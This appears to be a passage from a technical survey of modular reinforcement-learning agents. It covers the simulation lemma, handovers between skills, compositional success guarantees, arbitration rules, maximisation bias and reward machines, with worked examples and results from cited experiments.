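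Many later experiments also found that DAgger and related methods do better than behaviour cloning. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) cautions that these experiments typically don't isolate the effect of the loss function, the formula that scores the policy's errors in training. The advantage of these methods may also come from something other than task length. A fair test would train both methods with the same loss function on tasks of several lengths and check whether the gap between them widens as the tasks get longer.

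### Errors in a learned model of the world

Some agents contain a world model, a learned module that predicts the next state and the reward for each action. A planner can then try out actions in the model before the robot takes them. A standard result, the simulation lemma, limits how far the model's forecast of the return can be from the truth. Suppose that true rewards lie between 0 and R and that the predicted reward is never off by more than εᵣ. Suppose also that, for every state and action, the predicted probabilities of the next states are within a total variation distance εₚ of the true ones. Then, for any fixed policy, the true and predicted expected returns differ by at most

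εᵣ/(1 − γ) + γεₚR/(1 − γ)²

The proof uses a recursion much like the one for a chain of modules. Let Δ be the largest difference between the true and predicted expected returns over all starting states. The first step contributes up to εᵣ through its reward. The model also puts up to εₚ of the probability on the wrong next states, and a wrong next state can be worth up to R/(1 − γ) more or less than the right one. From the next state onwards, the remaining difference is again at most Δ, discounted by γ. Together,

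Δ ≤ εᵣ + γεₚR/(1 − γ) + γΔ

and solving for Δ gives the lemma.

A wrong reward affects only its own step, so the first term grows in proportion to the horizon 1/(1 − γ). The second term grows with the square of the horizon because a wrong transition can occur at any step and change everything after it. The next table gives both terms for R = 1 and errors of 0.01.

| γ | Horizon | Reward term | Transition term | Largest possible return |
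|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 0.1 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 1 | 99 | 100 |

At γ = 0.99, a 1% error in the transitions makes the bound as large as the largest possible return, so the bound guarantees nothing. The actual error may be far smaller than the bound. For example, if the robot goes back to the same charging dock after every delivery, a wrong prediction about one corridor affects the forecast only until the robot reaches the dock.

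The lemma's main weakness in practice is that it requires small errors for every action in every state, while a learned model is usually accurate only where it has had data. If the errors stay within the limits everywhere, a planner that picks the policy with the best forecast loses at most twice the bound, because it may overrate its choice and underrate the best policy. Otherwise, the planner tends to pick policies that lead to states where the model's forecasts are too high. For example, a model trained without glass doors may predict that the robot can drive through one, and the planner will then choose that route because it is the shortest. Data from the planner's own runs would correct this, for the same reason that DAgger trains on the states the learner itself visits.

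### Handovers between skills

When skills run one after another, each skill starts from the state in which the previous one stopped. Suppose a delivery takes three skills, namely driving to the shelf, grasping the parcel and driving to the recipient. Each succeeds 95% of the time from the starting states it had in training, so the product rule gives 0.95³, or 86%. But if the grasping skill always had the robot parked squarely in front of the shelf during training, and the driving skill often stops at an angle, the grasping skill will do worse in the chain. If the last two skills each succeed only 80% of the time from the states they actually receive, the chain succeeds in

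0.95 × 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.61

of deliveries. None of the skills has changed. The calculation is exact, without any assumption of independence, if each rate counts only the runs in which all earlier skills succeeded.

Gigliotti and colleagues give several examples from their own experiments. Their humanoid learned to jump from a stationary crouch, and the jump fails if the robot is still moving when the jumping skill takes over. A wheeled robot can make a tight turn safely at the speed used in training but rolls over at cruising speed. On a cart with a hinged pole, one skill swings the pole up and another balances it. The balancing skill works only when the pole is close to vertical, so the pole falls if the handover comes too early or too late.

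The options framework, a standard way to describe skills, deals with this by giving each skill an initiation set, the states from which it may start. The chain is sound if each skill stops inside the next one's initiation set. Gigliotti and colleagues point out that this no longer holds when another module can interrupt a skill at any moment. Most systems then bring the robot to rest before the next skill starts. This works for the jump, but the robot loses momentum that would have helped it.

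Another remedy is to train the next skill from a wider range of starting states. In one experiment, a robot had to keep walking after kicking a ball. Its walking skill had been trained under such varied conditions that it could recover from the kick without extra training. A third remedy is to insert a short-lived policy, which Gigliotti and colleagues call a bridge, that moves the robot from its current state to one where the next skill can succeed. They trained the bridge to fill in missing pieces of recorded human movement. It takes the robot from walking into a jump without a stop, but so far they report only videos and no success rates.

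The outgoing skill can also learn to stop in a better place. This is the idea of T-STAR, a method that Lee, Lim and colleagues published in 2021. As Gigliotti and colleagues describe it, T-STAR fine-tunes each skill so that its final states fall among those from which the next skill can start. The method's name for this is terminal-state regularisation, and in a simple form it adds a bonus to the reward at the moment the skill stops:

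final reward = task reward + λD(s)

Here s is the state in which the skill stops, D(s) is a classifier's score between 0 and 1 for how closely s resembles a good starting state for the next skill, and λ sets the size of the bonus. The driving skill would then earn more for parking squarely than at an angle, although both count as reaching the shelf. If this lowered the first skill's success rate from 95% to 93% but raised the rate of each of the later two from 80% to 90%, the chain would succeed in 75% of deliveries instead of 61%.

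A skill that accepts more varied start states may produce more varied end states, and the next skill in the chain must then accept an even wider range. Changing where skills stop, as well as where they can start, can limit this spread, but it makes the skills depend on each other. A driving skill tuned to one grasping skill may park badly for its replacement, so a change to one module can force engineers to retrain another.

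Anyone who replaces a skill also needs to know whether testing that skill alone is enough. In *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) swapped different versions of skills into chains for simulated robot arms. On a task where two arms put a peg in a hole, one version succeeded in 88% of tests by itself, while the others succeeded in at most 32%. Including the strong version changed the chain's success rate by up to 52 percentage points. When the researchers blended the weights of a strong and a weak network in varying proportions, the skill's own success rate and the chain's had a correlation of 0.94.

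When differences are this large, testing a skill alone can be useful even if there is a mismatch at the handovers. Testing single skills gave the right result for 75% of 48 updates, the same share as testing the full chain, which is also subject to chance errors. But on a task with a door, a module that was much better than the alternatives at the last phase did not improve the chain. A good final skill can't help if earlier skills seldom bring the robot to the point where it starts.

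### Minimum success rates and a guarantee for the whole

In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality*, Neary, Samyal and colleagues (2023) developed a framework that can guarantee a minimum success rate for a chain of skills before it is run. Each skill has a policy, a time limit, and sets of entry and exit states. A skill succeeds if its policy takes the agent from an entry state to an exit state within the time limit. The skill's specification is a minimum success probability p, which must hold from every entry state.

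The framework also requires each skill's exit set to be either entirely inside or entirely outside any given entry set. The same skills can therefore follow a successful skill wherever in its exit set it stopped. This allows planning with a small high-level model, in which each state is a group of real states that permit the same next skills, and the actions are the skills. A skill leads to its exit group with probability p and otherwise to a single failure state. The model is parametric, meaning that the probabilities p are to be chosen or estimated, rather than fixed numbers.

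Neary and colleagues prove that if every skill meets its minimum success probability from every entry state, the real system reaches the goal at least as often as the model predicts. After some skills have succeeded, the robot may be in any of several entry states for the next one, with unknown probabilities. Since the next skill succeeds with probability at least p from each of these states, its overall chance of success is at least p whatever those probabilities are. Multiplying the minimums along a path gives a lower limit for that path, and adding the limits for all paths to the goal gives a lower limit on the probability of reaching it. For the three delivery skills, minimums of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.80 would guarantee a success probability of about 61%.

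The model can also turn a target for the whole system into a minimum success probability for each skill. An optimiser looks for the minimums with the smallest sum that still let some plan meet the overall target. Neary and colleagues tried this in a grid labyrinth with twelve skills, most of which cross one room. Each action has a 10% chance of slipping and producing a different action, touching lava ends the attempt, and the robot must reach the goal with a probability of at least 0.95.

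The optimiser first chose the shortest route, which passes through rooms with lava. This route needs four skills, and the skill for the upper lava room had a target success rate of 0.97. After 500,000 training steps, the maximum allowed, the skill had reached only 0.88. The procedure set 0.88 as the skill's upper limit and solved the problem again. The new plan took a longer route that avoided the lava and required 0.99 from each of five other skills, since 0.99⁵ is just over 0.95. Those skills reached their targets, and the whole system's success rate rose above 0.95. In a version where the agent saw only images of its immediate surroundings, the skill for the lava room reached 0.94. The model then predicted a success rate of 0.91 for the whole task, and the procedure again changed the route.

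Skills with known minimum success probabilities can also be reused in new tasks. Neary and colleagues built four labyrinths from the same six rooms and trained a system on them in turn. By the fourth, the system already had a suitable skill for every room on the route, and before it took a step there, the model predicted that it would meet the target success probability of 0.95.

### How far the guarantee holds

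The theorem requires the minimum success rate over all entry states, but the experiments measured something closer to an average. For each skill in the grid labyrinth, Neary and colleagues ran the policy 300 times from entry states drawn uniformly at random and recorded how often it succeeded. Suppose a skill succeeds 99% of the time from nine-tenths of its entry states and 60% of the time from the rest. Its measured success rate will be about 95%, but if the previous skill always stops in the worse tenth, it will succeed only 60% of the time. Neary and colleagues call their estimates rough, especially in a version with continuous positions and speeds, which has infinitely many entry states. In the grid labyrinth, the model's predictions were close to the measured success rate of the whole system, so using averages seems to have caused little error there.

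When the target success rate is high, a skill can also appear to meet it by chance. A skill with a true success rate of 0.98 has about a 15% chance of succeeding in at least 99% of 300 runs. If all five skills on the safe route had a true rate of 0.98, the guaranteed rate would be 0.90 rather than 0.95. The procedure makes lucky results more likely because it tests skills repeatedly during training and stops once the estimates are high enough. Even for a single entry state, it takes 299 runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a skill's success rate is at least 0.99. Engineers could retest the finished skills with fresh runs, concentrating on the entry states that looked worst.

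The framework also assumes that something stops each skill as soon as it reaches an exit state. On a real robot, the stopping signal often comes from another learned module. If the delivery robot's detector signals arrival when the robot is still 20 cm short of the shelf, the grasping skill starts outside its entry set, and the guarantee no longer covers what happens next. The guarantee also doesn't apply if conditions differ from those in the tests, for instance because the floor has become slippery.

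Even when all the premises hold, the guarantee may be too low to be useful. In the earlier example of ten stages, each stage is right 99% of the time in clear weather and 59% in fog, and the chain succeeds in 81% of deliveries. If the entry states include fog, each skill's minimum is 0.59, and the chain's guarantee is only 0.5%. Excluding fog raises the guarantee to 90%, but only for clear days. The theorem does not need to assume independence because it uses each skill's success rate from its worst entry state, even if the chain would hardly ever encounter ten such states in a row.

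### Composed tasks under changed conditions

*RoboHiMan* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests how well robot policies combine skills in altered surroundings. A simulated robot arm performs ten single-skill tasks, such as opening a drawer or taking a box out of a cupboard, and twelve tasks that combine several skills. Perturbed versions of these tasks change the colour, texture or size of objects, the lighting or the camera position, or add distracting objects. Including these versions, there are 114 single-skill tasks and 144 composed ones.

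The experimenters trained four policies on four data sets, each including the previous one. They tested each policy alone, with only the overall instruction, and then with a rule-based or learned planner that gave it one subtask at a time. The rule-based planner uses annotated stages of the task and moves to the next subtask when contact between gripper and object changes. Using it is close to oracle substitution, which replaces a learned module with a perfect version to measure how much the module's errors reduce performance. The learned planner was the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL, trained on data from the same benchmark. The table gives success rates for two of the policies with the rule-based planner, combining normal and perturbed tasks.

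| Training demonstrations | RVT-2, single skills | RVT-2, composed tasks | 3D Diffuser Actor, single skills | 3D Diffuser Actor, composed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1: 20 for each single-skill task | 59.0% | 28.1% | 75.9% | 0.4% |
| Level 2: also 1 for each perturbed single-skill task | 67.8% | 28.7% | 88.2% | 14.3% |
| Level 3: also 5 for each of four composed tasks | 65.3% | 35.7% | 88.0% | 6.2% |
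| Level 4: also 1 for each perturbed version of those four | 60.3% | 39.5% | 89.8% | 33.5% |

The other two policies, π₀ and π₀.₅, reached at most 10.5% on composed tasks. Without any planner, none of the four exceeded 0.6%.

The level 1 results show that single-skill tests can be misleading, because the policy that was better at single skills was far worse at combining them. Judging by their descriptions, the composed tasks take between two and five skills. If all skills were equally hard and the handovers did no harm, the product rule would predict success rates on composed tasks of about 25% for RVT-2 and about 48% for 3D Diffuser Actor. RVT-2 achieved 28%, and 3D Diffuser Actor achieved 0.4%. Bad plans are an unlikely explanation, since the planner supplied the subtasks. 3D Diffuser Actor may have failed in the unfamiliar states that earlier skills left behind, and the rule for changing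 subtasks may also have suited it badly.

The learned planner added large errors. At level 4, it lowered RVT-2's success on composed tasks from 39.5% to 1.3%. When Chen and colleagues tested the planner separately on recorded images from these tasks, it named the right subtask 30.5% of the time. Multiplying 30.5% by RVT-2's 39.5% gives 12%, far above the observed 1.3%. A composed task requires several correct choices, and one wrong subtask can put the robot in a state that neither module can handle.

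A test on a real robot arm showed a similar pattern with smaller differences. Using π₀.₅ as its policy, the arm succeeded in 47.5% of trials on four composed tasks with a rule-based planner and 17.5% without a planner. When the experimenters added distracting objects, moved things or otherwise interfered, the rates were 27.5% with the planner and 10% without. Each rate comes from only 40 trials.

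Chen and colleagues conclude that perturbed demonstrations of composed tasks improve robustness on those tasks, while perturbed demonstrations of single skills add little. The averages mostly support this. For RVT-2, adding perturbed single-skill data at level 2 raised success on composed tasks by 0.6 percentage points, and adding perturbed composed data at level 4 raised it by 3.8. 3D Diffuser Actor gained 13.9 and 27.3 points, so single-skill data also helped it considerably. The other two policies gained nothing at level 2 and about 5 points at level 4. Composed demonstrations may help more because they show each skill starting from the states that the previous skill produces, which single-skill demonstrations do not.

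The comparison is incomplete because the levels always add data in the same order, so no policy trained on perturbed composed tasks without first having the perturbed single skills. On tests with all perturbations applied at once, RVT-2 improved from 6.0% to 17.9% at level 3, when it received unperturbed composed demonstrations, and did not improve further at level 4. It seems to have benefited more from seeing skills in sequence than from seeing them perturbed. The gains also depend partly on familiar tasks, since four of the twelve composed tasks in the test were in the training data at levels 3 and 4. On the other eight, π₀ and π₀.₅ failed almost completely.

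## Choosing among modules when some of them are wrong

When several modules propose actions at once, an arbiter can keep the agent from acting on a bad proposal if another module has made a good one. How often it succeeds depends on the rule for combining the proposals and on the kind of error.

### Selecting, blending and adding

Suppose the delivery robot has three route planners and reaches a junction where it can take the short corridor, go the long way round or wait. The corridor is crowded, and the true expected returns of the three options are 2, 6 and 5. Two planners estimate these returns correctly. The third ignores crowds, so it estimates 7, 6 and 5 and ranks the corridor first.

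If a hard arbiter picks each planner equally often, the robot enters the corridor one time in three, and its average return is 4.67. A soft arbiter that blends the planners with equal weights gives the corridor a probability of 1/3 and the long way 2/3, if each planner puts all its probability on its favourite option. A robot that draws its action from this blend therefore also averages 4.67. With the same weights, the two rules always agree, because drawing a module with probability wᵢ and then an action from that module gives each action the same overall probability as the weighted average. Blending does better only if the robot takes the most probable action, which here amounts to a majority vote, or if the arbiter learns better weights.

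A third rule adds up the modules' action values and takes the action with the highest total:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + Q₃(s, a)

The totals are 11, 18 and 15, so the robot goes the long way. A fourth rule picks the action with the highest single estimate from any planner. The highest estimate is the third planner's 7, so the robot enters the corridor. The table gives the average return under each rule for three kinds of error in the third planner.

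| Rule | Overrates the corridor | Overrates it, and all its estimates are ten times too large | Gives every option a 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard selection, each planner equally often | 4.67 | 4.67 | 5.44 |
| Equal blend, action drawn at random | 4.67 | 4.67 | 5.44 |
| Equal blend, most probable action | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Highest total | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Highest single estimate | 2 | 2 | 6 |

When the planners' estimates are added, a planner that gives every option the same value doesn't affect the choice, because it raises all the totals equally. But a planner with inflated numbers can outweigh the other two. Choosing the option with the highest single estimate does worst in this table, but it can do better in other situations. If only one planner's map included a newly opened lift, that planner's high estimate would decide the route, whereas under voting the two planners with outdated maps would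 outvote it.

### A guarantee for acting on the largest estimate

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, proved a guarantee for this last rule, which they call generalised policy improvement. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the true action value for module i's policy, and let qᵢ(s, a) be the agent's estimate of it. In every state, the agent takes the action that has the highest estimate from any module, and it chooses afresh at the next step. If no estimate is off by more than ε, for any module, state or action, the expected return Q of the composed policy satisfies

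Q(s, a) ≥ maxᵢ Qᵢ(s, a) − 2ε/(1 − γ)

The agent therefore does at most 2ε/(1 − γ) worse than the best module. With exact estimates it does at least as well as the best module, and it may do better, for instance if one planner is good in the east building and another in the west.

The proof compares the largest estimate, m(s, a) = maxᵢ qᵢ(s, a), with the largest true value, M(s, a) = maxᵢ Qᵢ(s, a). These differ by at most ε, because changing each number in a list by at most ε changes the maximum by at most ε.

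Next, suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives the reward r and arrives in state s′. There it picks the action with the highest m. The value of m for this action is at least as high as for the action module i would have picked, which in turn is at least Qᵢ for that action minus ε. Averaged over the possible next states, this gives

r + γm(s′, agent's choice) ≥ r + γQᵢ(s′, module i's choice) − γε

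The right-hand side averages Qᵢ(s, a) − γε, by the definition of Qᵢ. The inequality holds for every module, so the left-hand side averages at least M(s, a) − γε, and therefore at least m(s, a) − (1 + γ)ε.

So if one real step followed by the estimate m replaces the estimate m at the start, the forecast falls by at most (1 + γ)ε. A second real step lowers it by at most γ times as much again, a third by γ² times as much, and so on. In the limit only real steps remain, and the forecast has become the composed policy's true expected return. The reductions add up to

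(1 + γ)ε/(1 − γ)

Finally, m may have been ε lower than M to begin with. Adding this ε gives 2ε/(1 − γ), which completes the proof.

The result extends the 2ε limit for a single argmax to an agent that makes such a choice at every step. With ε = 0.1, the bound is 2 for γ = 0.9 and 20 for γ = 0.99. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, each bound is a fifth of the largest possible return for that γ.

A worst-case bound can be larger than an agent's usual loss. The agent loses the full amount only if its estimates mislead it at every step, by as much as ε allows and in the most harmful direction. The bound also depends on the largest error anywhere. The third planner overrates the corridor by 5 at one junction, which makes the bound 100 for γ = 0.9, even in parts of the building where all three planners are right.

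The comparison is also only with the best module, so if all the planners share a flaw, the agent can match the best of them and still do badly. For modules trained on other tasks in the same surroundings, Barreto and colleagues bound the loss compared with the best possible policy. If the new task's rewards differ by at most d from those of the most similar training task, the loss is at most 2(d + ε)/(1 − γ). With d = 0.1, the two bounds above double to 4 and 40. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2018) adds a term for an agent that evaluates its modules with only an approximation of the new rewards.

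### Why the largest estimate is usually too high

Adding modules tends to make the biggest error larger, even though the number of modules does not appear in the bound. Suppose several modules have the same true value, and each estimate has independent, normally distributed noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the largest is too high by an average of 0.56 with two modules and 1.54 with ten, because it is the one with the most positive error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) illustrates this effect, known as maximisation bias, with action values instead of modules.

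They also prove that the bias doesn't depend on independent errors or on a bell curve. If k options have the same true value V, and their errors add up to zero and have a mean square of C, the largest estimate is at least

V + √(C/(k − 1))

This minimum falls as k grows, but it is reached only if one option's estimate is far too low and all the others are slightly too high by the same amount. With more typical errors, the average bias grows with k. For independent errors spread evenly between −1 and 1, it is (k − 1)/(k + 1), or 0.33 for two options and 0.82 for ten.

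Noisy estimates harm an agent when they make a bad option look better than a good one. If the options are equally good, it doesn't matter which one the agent picks. Suppose one planner's route is worth 1 and its estimate is exact, while every other planner's route is worth 0 and its estimate has independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. With one other planner, the estimate for the worthless route exceeds 1 in 16% of cases. With nine others, at least one estimate exceeds 1 in 79% of cases, so an agent that picks the route with the highest estimate will usually pick a worthless one.

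Overestimates can also spread while an agent learns. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, moves each action value towards the reward plus γ times the largest estimated value in the next state. An overestimate in one state therefore raises the estimates for the states that lead to it. Van Hasselt and colleagues note that this might be harmless if all values rose equally, but in practice they don't. On several Atari games, a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates action values with a neural network, greatly overestimated its future score, and its actual scores dropped when the overestimation began. In the remedy, Double DQN, one network picks the action and a second supplies its value, so an overestimate in the first inflates the result only if the second shares it. Double DQN made the estimates more accurate and raised the scores on several games.

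The second network is an older copy of the first, so their errors are partly common-cause, and *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the correction as partial. The original method with two separately trained estimates can err in the other direction, as *Regularized Q-learning through Robust Averaging* (2024) points out, and make values too low. More data also helps only slowly. For ordinary Q-learning in a simple test problem, *ADDQ* (2025) derives a minimum for the expected overestimate that is of the order

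σ√(k log k)/√n

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, k the number of actions and n the number of episodes. Halving this minimum takes four times as many episodes.

A second set of estimates corrects the return that the agent expects, but the arbiter still chooses a module using the first set. Barreto and colleagues acknowledge that an overestimated value may determine the agent's action. In their experiments, the agent therefore keeps training the value function that gave the largest estimate, so choosing an overrated module produces data that lower its estimate. This does little for an underrated module, which the agent seldom chooses, and it stops working when learning stops.

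An arbiter can also overestimate modules it has not tried. *Cooperative and Competitive Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* describes an arbiter that chooses among several learning modules by their estimated values. If rewards are never positive and all estimates start at zero, untried modules may keep higher estimates than tried ones, and the arbiter may pick the worst module.

### Modules with different reward scales

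Adding values makes sense only if all the modules measure return in the same units. Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, show what happens when they don't, using a grid world where a rabbit has to find food and avoid a wolf, with one module for each goal. The food module receives a reward of 1 for eating and −0.1 for every other step. The wolf module receives −1 when the wolf catches the rabbit and 0.1 for every other step.

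Suppose the wolf is far away. A step towards the food has a value of 0.80 in the food module and 0.90 in the wolf module, and a step away from it has values of 0.50 and 0.95. The totals are 1.70 and 1.45, so the rabbit steps towards the food. If the wolf module's programmer had used rewards ten times as large, the totals would be 9.8 and 10.0, and the rabbit would step away from the food, even though the wolf module would still rank the steps the same way. Rescaling each module's values to a common range in every state would remove the factor of ten, but it would also make a distant wolf count as much as a near one.

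There is no perfect voting rule either. Simpkins and Isbell cite a 2006 result by Bhat, Isbell and Mateas, who applied Arrow's theorem on elections to modules. With three or more actions, no arbitration rule can satisfy five conditions together:

- It works for any set of modules.
- It follows a preference that all modules share.
- The availability of a third action does not affect how modules compare two others.
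- Rescaling one module's values does not change the choice.
- No single module always gets its way.

Simpkins and Isbell's algorithm, Arbi-Q, gives up the last condition by treating the arbiter as a special module that always decides. The arbiter is a reinforcement learner that picks a module in each state, and that module picks the agent's action. The arbiter learns how good each module is in each state from a separate reward for the whole agent. It never uses the modules' values, so their scale can't influence it.

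When the modules' rewards had matching scales, Arbi-Q and the agent that adds values did about equally well. Simpkins and Isbell then multiplied the wolf module's rewards by ten, and the agent that adds values settled at a lower score, while Arbi-Q's score did not fall. However, someone has to write the arbiter's reward, and here it was the same score used to compare the two methods: 1 for eating, 0.5 for a step without food or wolf, and 0 for being eaten. The agent that adds values never received this score, which gave Arbi-Q some advantage. Immunity to scale also follows directly from Arbi-Q's design. The experiment doesn't show how well the arbiter handles bad advice, because the rescaled module's advice was still good.

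An arbiter may also have more to learn than the modules. On a 5-by-5 grid, each module tracks only the rabbit and one other thing, so it needs to distinguish 625 states, while an arbiter that tracks the rabbit, the food and the wolf must distinguish 15,625.

### Learning to ignore useless modules

A learned arbiter can also identify which modules are useless. Wolf and Musolesi's lava result with five random modules comes from a larger experiment in a 2024 version of their paper. The experiment used four tasks from Minigrid, a collection of small grid worlds. In LavaCrossing, the agent has to find the gap in a stream of lava. In the two DoorKey tasks, it picks up a key and unlocks a door on the way to the goal. In Empty, it only has to reach the goal.

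The agent had four modules: a set of rules, a skill trained on another task, a database of earlier runs that it searched for similar situations, and a policy that it continued to train. Wolf and Musolesi added up to five random modules, each giving all seven actions the same probability. They trained the arbiter with these modules in place and repeated every setting with ten random seeds. The table gives the average final reward.

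| Task | Arbiter | No random modules | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaCrossing | Blending | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| LavaCrossing | Hard selection | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| DoorKey 6x6 | Blending | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| DoorKey 6x6 | Hard selection | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| DoorKey 8x8 | Blending | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| DoorKey 8x8 | Hard selection | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
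| Empty 16x16 | Blending | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Empty 16x16 | Hard selection | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.06 |

Wolf and Musolesi write that blending reaches near-optimal reward regardless of the number of random modules. Their results support this on LavaCrossing and the smaller DoorKey task, but not on DoorKey 8x8, where the average reward fell from 0.94 to 0.57 with three random modules and 0.70 with five. The paper reports a spread of 0.51 around the 0.57 average. If this is one standard deviation, as the paper's other tables suggest, it is about the largest possible for ten rewards between 0 and 1 with that average. In that case, some runs must have nearly solved the task while others earned almost nothing, and the difference between 0.57 and 0.70 may be chance.

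Some of these losses may reflect slower learning that more training would make up. Training lasted 1.5 million frames on LavaCrossing but 300,000 on DoorKey 8x8 and 150,000 on Empty. In a related experiment on Empty, all agents earned roughly the same reward after 500,000 frames.

Two other designs did better than hard selection. KoGuN, which gives the modules' proposals to a learned policy as extra input, fell only from 0.90 to 0.89 on LavaCrossing with five random modules. KIAN, which also weights modules but does so differently, fell from 0.87 to 0.75. On DoorKey 8x8, KoGuN fell from 0.22 to 0.02 and KIAN from 0.61 to 0.26. Blending also got worse there, but it was clearly the best of the four.

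The poor results of hard selection can't be due only to its inability to combine several modules' preferences, which Wolf and Musolesi give as the main cause. Their agent draws a module from the arbiter's probabilities and then an action from that module, which gives the same action probabilities as blending with the same weights. The difference must therefore arise in training. With blending, each update takes account of how probable every module had made the chosen action. With hard selection, the update relies on one randomly drawn module and a smoothed approximation of the choice, and a random module can get credit for a lucky action. In a separate test on DoorKey 6x6, hard selection worked best with more smoothing than in the main experiments, which supports this explanation and means that a better-tuned hard arbiter might have lost less performance.

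The experiment shows that an arbiter can learn to ignore modules that were useless from the start, but an arbiter may keep relying on a module that fails after training. If it has learned to rely on the rules when the agent is near lava, it will give them the same weight after they fail, unless it is still learning or its input reveals the fault.

The trainable policy may explain some of the robustness, since the arbiter could shift weight to it from all the other modules. In the paper's main comparison, a policy trained without any modules reached 0.93 on Empty and 0.62 on LavaCrossing, but only 0.13 on DoorKey 6x6 and 0.01 on DoorKey 8x8. So the agent still needed the useful modules in the DoorKey tasks, at least to get started.

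A random module is also easier to tolerate than one that is confidently wrong. Suppose an agent walks beside lava for five steps, and the arbiter gives a weight of 0.7 to a module that always avoids the lava. If the other 0.3 goes to a module that picks randomly among seven actions, one of which leads into the lava, the agent has a 0.3/7, or 4.3%, chance of stepping in at each step and survives all five steps 80% of the time. If the 0.3 goes to a module that always steps into the lava, the agent survives 17% of the time. The arbiter might learn to avoid this second module sooner, however, because it would incur penalties so regularly during training. The hardest case is probably a module that is right often enough to earn a large weight but confidently wrong in rare situations. Wolf and Musolesi tested neither this kind of module nor one that is always wrong.

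In another arrangement, the rule module can veto actions whatever its weight. If the rules are perfectly accurate and cover every case, the agent never takes an unsafe action. But the arbiter can't learn to discount a mistaken veto, so if a rule wrongly detected lava in the only gap, the agent could never cross.

### Separate drives and a single network

Other experiments leave the modules intact and disturb the agent from outside, to test whether a composed agent copes better than a single network. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) simulates an agent with four needs, comparable to food or water. The level of each need falls slowly and rises when the agent moves to a place with the right resource. The agent has to keep all four levels close to 5.

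Dulberg and colleagues compared two agents that had to keep four levels near their targets. One was a single deep Q-network rewarded for reducing a combined measure of all four deviations. The other added up the action values of four smaller networks, each rewarded for reducing one deviation. Both agents had about 1.09 million trainable parameters and kept learning throughout a run of 30,000 steps. At step 15,000, the experimenters fixed the fourth level at 20, a value neither agent had met before. In 50 runs of each agent, the other three levels drifted under the single network, with no clear recovery, but stayed stable under the modular agent.

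Part of this difference probably comes from the reward formula. The single network's reward is the reduction, at each step, in

D = √(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + d₃⁴ + d₄⁴)

where d₁ to d₄ are the distances of the four levels from their targets. If three levels are on target and the fourth is off by 1, correcting it earns a reward of 1. Once the experimenters have fixed the fourth level, d₄ is 15, and the same correction to one of the other levels earns

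√(15⁴ + 1) − √(15⁴) ≈ 0.002

The separate networks' rewards don't shrink in this way, because each depends on only one need. The single network therefore lost most of its learning signal just as it received an unfamiliar input. The four networks received that input too, since each observes all four levels, so the experiment is better evidence for keeping rewards separate than for dividing up the network. A fairer test would train the single network on the sum of the four rewards.

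A follow-up, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), found that modular agents were also robust in changing environments and coped well as the number of needs grew. It attributes these advantages to more efficient internal representations and to exploration produced by the modular design. An action that serves one need exposes the modules for the other needs to situations they would not have reached on their own.

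Later tests with other tasks mostly favour modular designs too, and they also disturb the agent's surroundings, movements or rewards instead of corrupting a module. *Communication in modular robotic motor control* (2026) compared two motor controllers with exactly 69,900 trainable parameters each. The modular one, with two sides that did not communicate, succeeded in 87.6% of trials on average, substantially more than the single network. At intermediate noise, single-network controllers succeeded in only 38% to 53% of trials. They seemed to recover at high noise, but the paper does not count this as better control because the recovery proved fragile when the experimenters strengthened the disturbance that the controller had to withstand while holding position.

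Specialisation may matter more than the number of modules. *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation* compared agents whose modules were specialised to different degrees. Those with less specialised modules formed less accurate beliefs and navigated worse when the experimenters made the controls three to four times as sensitive or pushed them off course.

Results on reliability are less uniform. *Insect-inspired modular architectures as inductive biases for reinforcement learning* (2026) tested agents that must switch between competing drives while a predator is near. The modular agent had a higher average return than a single recurrent network, but its returns varied more across random seeds, so training it only once is riskier. In *Modular Reinforcement Learning For Cooperative Swarms* (2026), simulated robots with a modular learner performed as well as before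 when the experimenters replaced a reward that serves the whole swarm with a purely self-interested one. A competing algorithm did much worse after the change, and the paper does not explain the difference.

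## Uncertain detections and what the policy should be told

The modules in the previous chapter proposed actions. A detector instead reports facts, and its designers must choose the form of the report. The detector can give a yes-or-no label, such as "parcel in gripper", or a confidence score for that label. The agent can also combine many scores into a belief about the state of the task and carry this belief from step to step. The choice matters most when the agent keeps a record of its progress, because one wrong detection can then make the record wrong for the rest of the task.

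### Reward machines

A reward machine is a record of this kind. Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced reward machines in 2018 for tasks whose reward depends on earlier events. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) defines a reward machine by a finite set of states, a set of events that a detector can report, a rule that gives the next state for each state and set of detected events, and a reward for each change of state. The states include a starting state, one for success and one for failure.

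In the main example, an agent on a 12-by-9 grid has to go to a coffee machine and then to an office without stepping on any decorations. The agent's position alone does not determine the reward, because reaching the office counts only after a visit to a coffee machine. The reward machine records whether the agent has made that visit.

| State | Detected at this step | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
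| Start | Coffee | Has coffee | 0 |
| Start | Coffee and office together | Done | 1 |
| Has coffee | Office | Done | 1 |
| Start or Has coffee | Decoration | Failed | −1 |
| Any | Anything else | Unchanged | 0 |

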